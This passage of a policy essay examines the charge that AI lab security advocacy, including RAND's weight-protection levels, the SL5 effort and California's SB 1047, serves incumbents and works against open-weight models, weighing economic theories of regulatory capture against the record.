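# The charge that AI lab security advocacy protects incumbents and closed models

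## What lab security means and what its critics allege

AI lab security means the measures that protect a developer's models, training systems and secrets from outside attackers and from its own staff. Since about 2023, people who work on AI safety and some of the leading developers have pressed for much stronger security, and some of them want governments to make it compulsory. Critics reply that compulsory security would favor the leading companies, because large companies can pay for guards, audits and isolated computers more easily than start-ups can. They also argue that lawmakers who accept that a powerful model must never leak will be more inclined to forbid developers from releasing one for anyone to download.

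The accusation is usually one of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. It combines several claims about costs, competition and influence, and some could be true even if others are false.

### Weights and copies

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network on thousands of specialised chips and gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs become useful. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines weights as the parameters that let a model map an input, such as a question, to an output, such as an answer.

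In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million, and called the finished product "just a bunch of numbers" that people can copy easily. Anyone who steals the file therefore gets the model without paying to train it. They can run it without permission and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour.

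A thief still needs costly hardware and skilled people to run a large model well, and CSET points out that many actors may lack the computing power to make much use of even a free model. The stolen file also contains neither the training data nor the training code, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them. The thief therefore gets one version of the model without the ability to build its successor, though Howard argues that full access to a strong model helps a good deal in building the next one.

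A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Customers send it requests over the internet, as ChatGPT users do, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse or shut accounts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models were the best-known early examples. "Open source" is a stricter term. Özcan and colleagues explain that it traditionally covers the code, data and methods too, and that many supposedly open AI releases leave these out.

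Open release lets a university or a small company build on a model that it could never have afforded to train, lets outsiders search the model for flaws, and makes customers less dependent on a handful of suppliers. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) also cites the models' use for work in which the data must stay on the premises, such as handling privileged legal material. But nobody can take a release back. Users can cheaply train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, and licence terms do little to restrain them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

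### Who wants the locks

RAND, a US research organisation, has published the most detailed plan for protecting weights, which ranks defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker they should stop. In July 2023 seven developers, including Meta as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to the White House that they would guard unreleased weights against intruders and insiders. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter security to more capable models.

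Misuse is the main worry. Once a copy leaves the lab, the developer loses every control over it that a closed model offers. Nobody can revoke a download, as Mishcon de Reya observes of open releases, or limit the rate of requests on someone else's hardware, or restore safeguards to a model that someone else controls. The same is true of stolen copies. Rivalry between states is another reason for lab security. A government that steals a frontier model, one at or near the highest current level of capability, saves the cost of training it. It also partly escapes foreign controls on the sale of advanced chips, because adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training one.

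A developer already has a commercial reason to guard its weights, since they are its main asset. The argument for also requiring security by law is that much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer doesn't bear the hospital's losses, so a company that protects only its own profits will spend too little on security. Security also slows research, so a careful company loses ground to a careless one unless a rule binds both. This is a standard economic case for regulation. A sincere safety advocate and a market leader who wants to burden its competitors can make it in the same words, which is a large part of why the dispute over motives persists.

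### Four claims inside the charge

The critics' charge contains four claims:

1. Cost: security has large fixed costs, and these weigh less on big firms than on small ones.
2. Entry: the requirements deter new companies from competing at all.
3. Spillover: arguments for protecting weights turn into arguments against publishing them.
4. Influence: incumbents, the companies already established in the market, shape the rules to their own advantage.

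Any of these charges can be true while the others are false. Officials could write a rule that drives small developers out of business even if no company lobbied them, and incumbents could write a rule that binds only themselves. An expensive rule can still deter no one if every plausible newcomer has already raised billions. A government can also require strict security at closed laboratories without restricting open releases.

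The spillover claim has a logical part and a political part. The logical part is that if a stolen copy of a particular model would be dangerous, a published copy would be too, since anyone who would have stolen it could download it instead. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't extend to open-weight models in general, most of which may be nowhere near that level of capability. A company's commercial reasons for guarding its own weights also have no bearing on whether others should publish theirs. The political part is the empirical question of whether lawmakers and lobbyists keep capability in view or move from "this model is too dangerous to leak" to "open models are dangerous".

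### What a fixed cost does

An example with invented figures illustrates the cost claim. Suppose an adequate security programme costs $50 million a year whatever the developer's size, and three developers have research budgets of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

| Annual research budget | Security as a share of it | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $950 million |
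| $10 billion | 0.5% | $9.95 billion |

The security burden on the smallest developer is one hundred times as heavy, relative to its budget, as the burden on the largest. The smallest developer loses half its research to a burden that would barely affect the largest.

This argument depends on the cost of security being fixed. If security cost each developer 5% of its budget, none would gain an advantage over another. Real programmes probably have both fixed and proportional costs, because a competent security team has a minimum size while the number of buildings and employees to protect grows with the company. If the $10 billion developer already spends the $50 million voluntarily, a legal requirement costs it nothing extra, while the $100 million developer still has to find the whole sum. If the rule covers only developers with budgets of $1 billion or more, the $100 million developer pays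 nothing, and the complaint is reduced to the difference between 5% of budget for a $1 billion developer and 0.5% for the $10 billion one.

Whether a security rule keeps a new competitor out of the market depends on the profit its founders expect as well as the cost of compliance. If the smallest developer is a company that has not yet been started, and security would cost it $50 million a year, founders who expect $40 million a year in profit before that cost would lose $10 million a year under the rule, so they would not start the company. Founders who expect $400 million would still go ahead. The security cost and the disadvantage against larger firms are the same in both cases.

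*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave economists their usual explanation of why a dominant firm might welcome such a rule. Antitrust law had long been concerned with predatory pricing, in which a company cuts its prices to drive competitors out and loses money until they leave. A company can also drive competitors out by raising their costs. This is faster and cheaper, because competitors with higher costs immediately produce less and charge more, even if none of them ever closes. The company doesn't need large cash reserves, and can even accept higher costs itself if its competitors' costs rise by enough more. On the invented figures, the $10 billion developer spends half a percent of its budget, while a challenger loses half of its own. The strategy could therefore be profitable, but showing that an AI company has attempted it requires evidence about that company.

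### Stigler's industries and Yandle's bootleggers

The influence claim goes back to the economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler reasoned that industries would try to use the state's power to prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise for their own benefit. They would seek, among other things, control over who may enter a market and restraints on substitute products. Stigler gave the example of butter producers, who would like to see margarine suppressed. A free open-weight model is a similar substitute for paid access to a closed model.

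Stigler concluded that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Readers have come to identify his article with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it. His conclusion is also too strong, and a largely admiring reassessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

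AI has features that make regulatory capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, names fast innovation, regulators who know much less than the companies, and resources concentrated in few hands. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer, so capture can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also acknowledges the risk of capture. It adds that the professions and industries AI threatens, from lawyers to media companies, have their own reasons to want a regulator on their side, which critics of AI companies tend to overlook.

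The analogy that best fits the security debate comes from Bruce Yandle, another economist. Baptists in parts of the American South disapproved of drinking and supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Critics of AI security advocacy cast safety researchers as the Baptists and closed developers as the bootleggers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, grants that such alliances need not be cynical. The two groups need not coordinate or even like each other, and one company may well contain both.

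### The charge takes shape in 2023

Howard's essay, dated 10 July 2023, began as a red-team review of the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation", meaning a deliberate attempt to find its faults. The paper called for safety standards for the most capable models, a supervisory authority and possibly licences. Howard noted that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

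Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen because no one can guarantee that its owner will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can get one only by keeping the full model from the public and letting people use a narrow service instead. People inside the company would still have the full model, which would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else. Licensing would also add a barrier to entry, since newcomers would need permission to build something as good, and it would give a small board so much power that companies would try to capture it. Open-weight developers would drop out altogether, because they can never promise what other people will do with a download. Howard proposed regulating uses instead, with liability for those who do harm and disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

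Howard predicted that those shut out would use blackmail, bribery and social engineering to obtain weights, so that the controls would leave powerful models with big companies and criminals. Strong lab security, if it works, answers half of this objection by keeping the weights from criminals. By Howard's reasoning, however, it also excludes everyone else more completely, so showing that the security works does not answer the other half. Critics, for their part, have to choose how much to emphasize each complaint, since control over weights cannot be both futile and overwhelmingly effective. Howard also relied on there being plenty of time, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, and that part of the case has become much less convincing.

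The charge reached the newspapers in the autumn. Fortune reported in September that the venture investor Bill Gurley was warning of regulatory capture in AI and praising open source. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told US lawmakers that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source work, although they would still have to "comply with things".

In the last days of October, the same week as a White House order on AI and a British summit on AI safety, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by Futurism. LeCun wrote that if their campaign of fear succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. The next day, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told an Australian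 newspaper that some large technology companies would prefer not to compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", in remarks that TechNewsWorld reprinted in *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. On Tuesday, Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind sought regulatory capture, as NBC Chicago reported in *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He named the spread of these systems to bad actors as one of three kinds of risk that deserved attention.

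Critics also made their case collectively in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. It conceded that people can abuse open models but argued that they can abuse proprietary ones too. It called the belief that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that the wrong kind of regulation concentrates power. LeCun and Ng signed it, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, who had no models to sell. Other signatories came from Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose businesses had a large stake in open models. The coalition therefore also fits Yandle's account of principled and self-interested groups supporting the same policy.

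In November, Ng (2023) widened the accusation in *Keep Open Source Free!*, writing that nonprofits and individuals as well as companies were exaggerating the risks, which gave lawmakers cover for rules that would hamper open source. Ng had also met a faction in the United States that wanted to slow the spread of open models to keep them from the country's adversaries. This was an early form of the spillover claim, and Ng attributed it to people who worried about foreign powers and had no product to protect. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, made the commercial version of the accusation in a Fortune report of December 2023, calling fears about open source "a classic regulatory capture approach" and comparing it to Microsoft's old hostility to free software.

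The critics objected to licensing, reporting duties and limits on open release. Hardly anyone objected to a laboratory securing its own systems, which Meta had just promised to do. The critics' economic reasoning also applies to security rules, since an audit costs money whatever it is for, but their evidence concerned other measures and does not carry over.

### What seventeen interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues' interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), is the natural place to start for systematic evidence on capture in AI policy. Kevin Wei, then a fellow at RAND, conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at US advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four with experts at European and British think tanks.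 The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems lawmakers talk about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. The status of technical experts and executives came up in 7, as did influence through the media. The sample was small and the team chose it partly for convenience, so the counts show what a group of informed people worried about but don't measure how often any of it happens.

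Unlike LeCun and Ng, a majority of the experts worried that capture would produce rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Interviewees mentioned companies that had tried to stretch the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise its computing thresholds so that fewer models would fall under it. Only three interviewees discussed using policy to affect competition, and two of them played it down. One said that developers were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

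Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than most commentators do, as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. This covers blocking a useful security requirement as well as writing one that shuts out competitors. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate is still going on. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, develop the worry about weak rules, arguing that companies can use both safety evaluations and open-source releases to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

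These findings are evidence against the assumption that big companies naturally want heavy regulation, but a narrower form of the charge against lab security still stands. The interviews covered AI policy in general and took place two years before much of the relevant legislation. The leading developers have since built very large businesses, so the first interviewee's reason for discounting moats no longer holds. One former congressional staffer also described how a big company might profit from strict rules. It gets its existing practices written into law, which spares it new spending and forces its competitors up to the same level, as in the invented example where the largest developer already pays for its security.

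### Motive and effect

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some public accusations of capture because they seem to serve the accuser's own interests. The accusations they cite include several by LeCun and by the investor Marc Andreessen. Meta had plans for open models, possibly as a common platform like Google's Android phone system, from which it could earn money through other services. The Decoder described that strategy in *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, but still took LeCun's views to be his own. He may have persuaded Meta to adopt openness.

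The arguments for lab security should also be judged separately from the interests of the people making them. Closed developers profit when governments treat open weights with suspicion, and they have sometimes been candid about it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, explained the company's retreat from openness partly by the danger of powerful models, but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", in remarks that Fortune's September article also carried. Critics can fairly quote that against OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether a hostile state can steal a frontier model's weights or what the state could do with them. People with no stake in the market can investigate those questions by studying attackers, defences and models.

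A laboratory's self-interest does matter when outsiders have to take its word, since it may be the only one that knows how often intruders have tried to get in or what a given defence costs. It also matters in the choice between remedies. If two rules would protect the weights equally well and a company backs the one that hurts its competitors more, that preference suggests self-interest. It matters in the details of a rule too, above all in where the thresholds are set. Mishcon de Reya accepts that exempting smaller developers is the right structure for Anthropic's 2026 proposals on model testing and a genuine attempt to meet the charge of capture, but does not want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone.

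Good motives don't guarantee good effects. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples in an essay on Stigler, summarised by the blog Conversable Economist (2022). American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that rules like these may do more good than harm and still damage competition. A security requirement could likewise stop a dangerous theft, push a few small developers out of the market and enrich a company that lobbied for it. Whether to call that capture would depend on how one weighs the theft against the lost competition.

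### Five questions for any measure

Arguments about sincerity rarely settle anything, so it helps to ask things about a particular security measure that have answers on the record.

1. Who wanted it? The influence claim needs incumbents who asked for the measure or shaped its text, and it weakens if they resisted.
2. Who would pay for it? This takes in the thresholds and exemptions, and what the largest developers were already spending.
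3. How did it treat open weights? A measure may exempt them, ignore them, or impose duties that no publisher of weights could meet.
4. Who opposed it? Opponents have interests too, and a large company that fights a rule is poor evidence that the rule was written for large companies.
5. What happened? Many proposals never become law, and those that do can change a great deal on the way. Where a measure took effect, one can look for the developers who left the market or stopped publishing their weights.

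## RAND's plan for protecting model weights

Most later work on lab security starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) examined what it would take to protect a frontier model's weights from theft. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth worked at Pattern Labs, a security company. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and four people who had previously worked at such companies. The others were two insider-threat specialists and 12 people from government security agencies and the security industry.

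The team sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill and infrastructure. It then listed 38 ways of stealing weights, each of which had been used in a real attack or was vouched for by enough experts. The list runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribed employees, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker and debated the scores in workshops. The team then assigned each defence, roughly, to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could use the route it blocks. Eight of the routes were probably feasible only for state-grade attackers.

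Staff of the companies that might one day face a security rule therefore helped decide what good security means, which modestly supports the influence claim. But it is hard to see who else could have described the labs' systems, and RAND presents its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
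| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, encryption, a cloud provider's ordinary protections |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A restricted interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
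| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND's urgent recommendations are mostly ordinary good practice. A lab should write a plan aimed at weight theft, keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software through which people use them. It should also watch for insiders, build overlapping defences, and pay skilled outsiders to attack the system. RAND thought labs could do most of this within about a year. The recommendations also include a harder measure, confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data even while a chip is processing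 it. This was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

The higher levels impose a much greater burden, which RAND describes mainly as lost productivity. SL4 sacrifices more productivity and convenience than any lower level, and may require changes to how data centres are set up. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It thought the missing defences might take about five years to develop and would probably need help from national security agencies.

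The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

The cost claim therefore depends heavily on which security level a rule requires. A start-up that rents computers from a large cloud provider gets part of SL1 with the rental. For SL4, it would have to wait for the provider to redesign its data centre, then pay whatever the provider charged. RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms.

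In the scope statement of its 2024 report, RAND wrote that once a developer has made a model public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". It added that decisions about opening future models "should be informed by whether their risks justify controlling access to them". RAND also advised labs to consider, when choosing a security level, whether people can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

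The RAND report supports the spillover claim only for models that would be dangerous if stolen. Anyone who uses the report to argue against open weights needs a separate risk assessment, and RAND called that kind of assessment a nascent field.

### Muffett and the Unix source code

Alec Muffett, a British security engineer who began working with large computers in 1985, thinks RAND's whole project is mistaken. RAND assumed that protecting frontier models will become more important as they improve, but Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that it will become less important. He has watched companies and governments try to control the Unix operating system's source code, strong cryptography, and copied music and films, and he thinks they failed each time.

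He bases most of his argument on Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned and universities ran on their computers. Researchers needed the source code, the human-readable text of the program, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal terms. People largely ignored the terms and copied the code in secret, and those who had it gained influence among their peers. This lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, whose code anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement. The Unix vendors then had to compete on openness and capability, but they started too late, and most versions of Unix died out or survived only in niches.

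Muffett sees the same thing happening faster in AI. By his account, hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers less than two years after a major company's model first leaked. He calls RAND's recommendations great security policy and would apply them to a corporate strategy document or a personnel database, but he considers them useless for frontier weights. He argues that a company stays ahead by giving its work away and improving it faster than its rivals can, and that a company relying on politicians and lawyers to protect its lead will lose it. He expects countries that embrace openness, perhaps China, Japan and India, to profit.

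Muffett recounts the history from his own memory, and argues from it that secrets get out and that a free equivalent eventually makes the secret worthless. Linux supports only the second argument, because its programmers wrote it without AT&T's code.

Unix is weak evidence that secrets get out, because AT&T gave the source code to many universities and relied on contracts to stop it from going further. Record companies likewise sold their songs to millions of people. RAND's plan, by contrast, concerns a file that the developer gives to nobody. The two early leaks that RAND mentions do fit Muffett's pattern, but those models had also been shared with outsiders. Meta had given its first Llama model to outside researchers in 2023, Mistral had given one of its models to early customers, and copies then reached the open internet.

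Source code is also easier to steal than model weights. A programmer can read it, learn from it and print it, and Muffett thinks he still has some of the printouts. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, as the think tank IAPS argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, and they are harder to smuggle out unnoticed. The know-how behind a model is more like the Unix code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Leaked know-how helps rivals build their own models sooner, even if the weights aren't stolen.

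That makes the argument about equivalents the stronger of Muffett's two. By his dates, Unix code was restricted for about twenty years before Linux became a credible replacement, while open models became good enough for his comparison less than two years after the first leak. More recent evidence also points to short leads. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that by most assessments China either has already matched the frontier models with strong hacking abilities or will do so in slightly less than a year. A Chinese lab might keep such a model closed, so the public might not be able to download one by then. Even a year's delay is worth having if defenders use it to repair the systems that the model could attack, as CSIS urges them to.

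Training costs are the best reason to doubt the comparison with Linux. Volunteers could write an operating system in their spare time because programming needs little equipment. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A free equivalent of a frontier model therefore depends on a company or state that can afford to train it and is willing to give it away, and that sponsor could change its mind. The 671-billion-parameter model in Muffett's example came from DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund had financed.

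Rising training costs also make theft more attractive. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicted that training runs would soon cost more than the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he says the practical goal is to make a model more expensive to steal than to build again. This is hard because, as RAND points out, a state that already has hackers and tools can mount one more attack for far less than the full cost of developing them.

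### Zuckerberg's thumb drive

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the weakness of lab security to argue for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter published alongside the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He argued that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would fail because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from making theft difficult. He predicted that if all models were closed, a few big companies and hostile states would probably have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. Howard had made a similar prediction in 2023.

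A large model's weights can fit on a thumb drive. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The hard part for a thief is getting the file onto the drive. Brundage points out that almost everyone who uses a model, including researchers at the lab, can do so without direct access to the weights, so engineers can restrict what data leaves the building.

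Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and takes up two terabytes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to extract the model through that connection. If the data centre has to send out a terabyte a day to serve its customers, two days would be enough. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they could work without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be both ineffective and crippling.

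Zuckerberg's low opinion of the companies' defences was reasonable when he wrote. Nearly a year later, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, estimated in a talk that most frontier labs were at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). On RAND's scale, a lab at SL3 cannot count on stopping even the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies.

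His conclusion needs a further step. If China is going to steal a model anyway, publishing it gives China little new, but it also gives the model to criminals whom SL3 would have stopped. That may be acceptable if criminals can't do much with the model, but it may be a terrible choice if the model could help them shut down hospitals.

Meta's policy has since changed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), which implies that it had stopped. Muse Glimmer, the model Meta released that day, is smaller than its rivals' leading models and can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Reuters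 quoted his promise that "even bigger models" would follow soon. He also attacked American "restrictions" that help "foreign labs", in the words of the headline on Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

The change doesn't refute Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, since what Meta did later doesn't affect whether he was right about espionage. But a company that opens only some of its models has to guard the others, and by his reasoning hostile states can probably get those too.

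### Locking a model now and publishing it later

Defenders of lab security can answer that a lab can publish a secured model whenever it chooses but cannot recall one that has leaked. Meta pledged in 2023 to guard its unreleased weights and went on publishing Llama models. RAND's scope statement is compatible with doing both, and Thiergart said her talk concerned only closed weights. Brundage wants much stronger protection for some models but also writes that the public gets "lots of benefits" from others being open.

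This answer works well for the period between training a model and deciding whether to release it, but less well when the lab has secured the model because its capabilities are dangerous, since they will still be dangerous after testing ends. The lab would have to delay release until defences had improved or somebody else had released an equivalent. By then the model would be worth less to the universities and start-ups that wanted it.

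The answer also assumes that the developer can pay. A small company that trains a model to give it away would have to buy guards and isolated computers for a few weeks of secrecy, with no sales of access to cover the cost. A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most such companies, but it would still apply to a newcomer that had just trained a frontier model, the competitor that incumbents have most reason to fear.

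Security that fails against one powerful state can still keep a model from thousands of weaker groups that would have access to it if it were published. This is also an answer to Zuckerberg's claim that theft makes closure pointless. A spy agency has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, because sharing it would give up the advantage and might reveal the theft.

That holds only while the thief keeps the file private. Criminals might sell copies, and an activist might post the weights online, which would have the same result as open release except that the developer would have had no chance to prepare. The argument also doesn't answer Zuckerberg's complaint about who is left out, since he warned about exactly the case where only the developer and one hostile state have the model. People who worry most about that state's power, or the developer's, may prefer general access, while those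 who worry most about terrorists and criminals will prefer a single theft to publication.

### The cost of SL5

In March 2025 the nonprofit SL5 Task Force set out to make RAND's top security level, SL5, achievable. It belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology and brings together lab executives, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and officials, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it leaves that decision to the labs.

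The group's first draft standard is Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to spend. To stop this attacker, a lab would do its development and training on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in enclaves inside that network, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. The lab would move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks, which might prevent it from spreading one training run across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

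They have in mind a lab that has nearly automated AI research and earns more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Such a lab could tolerate a sealed network much more easily than a company whose income depends on millions of customers.

RAND has also revised its verdict for data centers that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed SL5 facilities of this kind and concluded that developers could build them now with proven technology. They would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they would not yet protect an ordinary commercial chatbot.

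Published cost estimates are scarce. Sella Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND report, gives a rough one in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Nevo recommends that the United States first build small prototypes and then full-scale SL5 facilities, which would need "tens of billions in funding". The figure covers building entire government-owned facilities, so it doesn't isolate the extra cost of security.

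No start-up could raise that sum for security, but under the proposal IFP published, the government would lead the construction. Public facilities could even help small developers if the government let them in. Admitting only the few largest labs would give those labs a subsidised advantage.

Brundage thinks the direct expense matters less than the delay. Restricting access to weights limits how many people can contribute to a project, and a measure that slowed research by half would be commercially untenable for a lab whose closest competitor is a few months behind. Delay slows large and small labs by a similar proportion, so it doesn't favour big companies the way fixed costs do. It benefits labs the rule doesn't cover, including foreign ones. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for research on confidential computing and for free, well-documented software that lets staff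 use a model without being able to copy it. He expects these public resources to be especially useful to developers with less money, which would also reduce the fixed costs.

The incumbents were closely involved in the SL5 draft. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and several former Google security executives, among others. It lists nobody as working for Meta or Mistral, but the list was unfinished and includes only contributors who agreed to be named. The incumbents would also have had a long way to go to meet the standard. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended, but did not require, levels between roughly SL2 and SL4, according to the blog AI Lab Watch. A requirement to meet SL5 soon would have hurt the leading labs badly, even if it hurt their competitors more.

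SL5 remains voluntary, though RAND's levels are moving closer to official standards. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, posted an agenda for a workshop on AI data-centre security that included talks on both the SL5 draft and a "RAND SL3 Standard". The law firm Wiley reported in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST has also published a draft analysis of the subject, in response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

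## California's bills on frontier models

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made lab security a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to secure them, test them and take reasonable care that they did not enable a catastrophe. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A milder bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

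The bill changed a good deal in seven months, and some of the best-known attacks on it concern wording that Wiener later removed.

### Whom SB 1047 covered

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model.

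In *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so the main compute and cost thresholds nearly coincided. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million. The $10 million threshold would have started to matter only after the price of computing fell by two-thirds.

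Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, then the most powerful open-weight model, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) cited an estimate that training runs were growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor would have exceeded the threshold in about eight months.

The first draft did not include the dollar figures. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little it had cost. Within days, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that this rule would reach start-ups as well as giants, because open-weight developers specialise in matching last year's best model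 at a fraction of its size. Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million condition when the bill moved to the Assembly. The claim that the bill would keep out new entrants was therefore much stronger in February than in August.

### The security duty

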